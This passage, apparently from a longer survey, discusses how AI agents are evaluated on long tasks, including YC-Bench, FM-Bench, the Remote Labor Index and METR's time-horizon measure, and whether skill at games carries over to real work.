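A model's runs can differ widely from their average. Sonnet lost money on average, but if its two bankrupt runs ended near zero, the third must have finished with about $300,000. One of Opus's runs ended with $750,000, so its other two averaged about $1.5 million. Given that spread, Opus's $60,000 lead over GLM-5 is very weak evidence that it is better at the task.

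A healthy balance can also hide bad decisions. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 12 contracts from dishonest clients and failed all of them, but completed enough other work to stay profitable. In a year with fewer good contracts, the same decisions might have bankrupted it.

He et al. call note-taking the strongest predictor of success, and the top three models wrote many more notes than most. But Sonnet wrote more often than GLM-5 and went bankrupt twice. In one run it wrote a correct formula for checking whether it could meet a deadline, along with a rule to do one task at a time. On the next turn it accepted four tasks without inspecting them. The prompt probably contributed, because it includes an instruction to run several tasks at once when possible.

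Grok's notes were also better than its decisions. It noted that it had only enough money for another month, then accepted work from a client for whom it had never completed a contract. Even Opus once took work from a client on its own blacklist. An agent has to write a useful rule, notice when it applies and follow it, and the final balance doesn't show which step failed.

The amount of history an agent can see also affects the result, and more isn't always better. GPT-5.4 Mini's average final funds more than doubled when the limit was raised from 20 turns to 30, while GPT-5.4 did best with 20. Each average comes from three runs, so a repeat could easily give different results.

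### Twenty years in charge of a football club

A year may be too short to show which strategy is best. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models a simulated football club to manage for 20 years. Each model buys players, negotiates contracts, picks teams and invests in facilities whose benefits come years later. It starts a fresh conversation at each of roughly 340 to 400 decision points and can carry plans forward only in its own notebook. The players and clubs are fictional, so a model can't use facts about real ones, though general knowledge of football management may still help.

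In one of the three simulated worlds, the ranking after five years had a correlation of only 0.19 with the final ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. Stopping the test after five years would have been cheaper, but DeepSeek V4 Pro would have won. It still led after ten years but finished 12th, while Claude Fable 5 rose from fifth after five years to first at the end.

Wang and colleagues also put all 15 models in one league, where they competed for the same players. Fable 5 won overall again, though ten models won the league title at least once. Kimi K2.6 fell from second to ninth, and DeepSeek rose from ninth to third. These changes suggest that a strategy can work well against fixed opponents and fail against ones that adapt. But Wang and colleagues ran the shared league only once, so some of the changes may be luck.

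FM-Bench's final score combines honours, growth in the club's value and the value of its squad. The honours part is 18 × ln(1 + H/60), where H is the number of honours points and a league title earns 100. The first title adds about 17.7 to the score, but the eleventh adds only 1.6. Someone who cared mainly about titles could reasonably rank the managers differently.

Some models again wrote good plans but didn't carry them out. In the shared league, Claude Opus 4.8 noted in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players. It made a similar note in year 19, but finished with about 2.1 billion of the game's credits unspent.

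The human comparison comes from only six people, who were playing the 20-year game against scripted opponents for the first time. Four were fired repeatedly and never finished. The best scored 74.6, about level with Gemini 3.5 Flash and well below Fable 5's average of 90.9. These results show that the game is difficult for newcomers, but not how well an experienced player would do.

### Work that a client would accept

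The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects, including 3D and game work. An agent's score is the share of projects on which people judge its work to be at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

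This is a very large improvement in 13 months. The newest figures all come from Anthropic's launch announcement, though, and no outside group appears to have published a run of Fable 5.2 on the index. Developers have previously published different scores for the same model on the same test. An error of a few points would hardly affect the rise from 2.5%, but an independent run would help check whether Fable really scores twice as high as Astra.

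Human acceptance is a closer measure of what customers want than milestones or simulated money. It can also reflect qualities that are hard to put in a rubric, such as whether an animation looks natural. But a nearly perfect 3D model rejected for one wrong material scores the same as a file that won't open. An overall acceptance rate also doesn't show whether the agent succeeds at 3D work as often as at other projects.

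The practical value of an acceptance rate depends on the cost of checking the work. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a job, an AI attempt costs $10 and checking it costs $20. If the client hires the freelancer whenever the attempt fails, the average cost is $30 + (1 − p) × $200, where p is the acceptance rate. At 41.3%, the average is about $147, which saves the client roughly a quarter. At 2.5%, it is $225, which is more than hiring the freelancer from the start. The client breaks even at an acceptance rate of 15%.

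### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not how long an agent can work alone, though people often read it that way.

To find the horizon, METR has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to its success rates. The curve has roughly the form P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the curve gives a success rate of 80% on tasks of 6 hours 45 minutes and 99% on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%, because measuring that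 would take many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

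Progress this fast makes horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and had often guessed how long they would take a human. Adding longer tasks makes it possible to measure longer horizons, but getting ten people to try one 27-hour task takes 270 hours of skilled work.

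Errors in the human times also affect the horizons. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it is if many people give up. Its testers also know less about each project than people who work on it daily, which makes the task look longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, about as large as the usual difference between two people, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how fast they grow.

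The time a task takes a human also isn't an even measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rose steadily after that. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

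Work that a program can't mark is even harder to measure, and METR now includes some of it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on such tasks, but it can't easily be expressed in hours.

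### Whether skill at games carries over to work

Games could be good practice for work because any long job requires planning, recovery from mistakes and accurate records. Agents also fail in similar ways in very different settings. Claude deleted its notes on a cave in *Pokémon Red* because it wrongly thought it had found the way through, and agents in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench stopped work because they wrongly thought they had finished. Sonnet and Opus 4.8 both ignored their own written advice, one in a start-up and the other at a football club. These cases suggest common weaknesses but don't show that a model better at games will also be better at work.

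The main reason for doubt is that games usually have clear goals, fast feedback and mistakes that are easy to recover from. A player who falls into lava can try again, but an agent that deletes a client's only copy of a file may not be able to restore it. The repair rate in the formula at the start therefore depends on the environment as well as the agent. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and can undo nine in ten of those errors completes a 100-step task 90% of the time. In a job where it makes errors at the same rate but can undo only half of them, its success rate falls to 61%.

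Business simulations are somewhat closer to real work. In YC-Bench, the agent learns that a client is dishonest only after contracts fail, and bankruptcy ends the run. In FM-Bench, investments take years to pay off. But both have fixed rules and a numerical score, whereas a freelancer may have to work out what a client means by "make it friendlier".

Games can be harder for AI than work tasks. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, models on average earned less than half the credit on each of the seven game and puzzle tasks, but at least half on 8 of the other 39 tasks, including the one legal task. Because every model attempted both kinds of task, comparing each model's score on the games with its score on the rest could directly test whether skill at games carries over to other tasks, although seven games would give only a rough answer.

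The direct evidence about messy work is mixed. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was checked automatically. Yet rising scores on the Remote Labor Index show that models have improved greatly at work that people judge. Models also got better at games over the same period, but this doesn't show that one improvement caused the other, because stronger models tend to be better at both.

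Astra and Fable 5.2 both score above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, but Fable's acceptance rate on freelance projects is about twice Astra's, according to Anthropic's figures. Models with nearly perfect scores on unfamiliar games can therefore perform very differently at work. However, these games are too easy to distinguish the two models, so a harder game might still predict which does better at work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that even software benchmarks transfer poorly. He compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For September 2026, he compares an extrapolated frontier horizon of 26.7 hours with company figures that work out to about 12 and 9 minutes.

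These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. The longer horizons are extrapolations from a general index of benchmark scores, not METR's own measurements. Employees may also give AI some problems that nobody could solve, an objection Naam discusses. Still, a gap this large would be surprising if benchmark results carried over well to office work, and games usually resemble office work less than software tests do.

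Testers could find out which features of a game make it easier than work by removing them one at a time. They could make death permanent, delay the feedback or replace "kill the dragon" with a vaguer request, and measure how far the same agent's score falls. Y Combinator's request for a "thriving" Minecraft civilisation was vague in this way, but it had no matching run with a clear goal for comparison.
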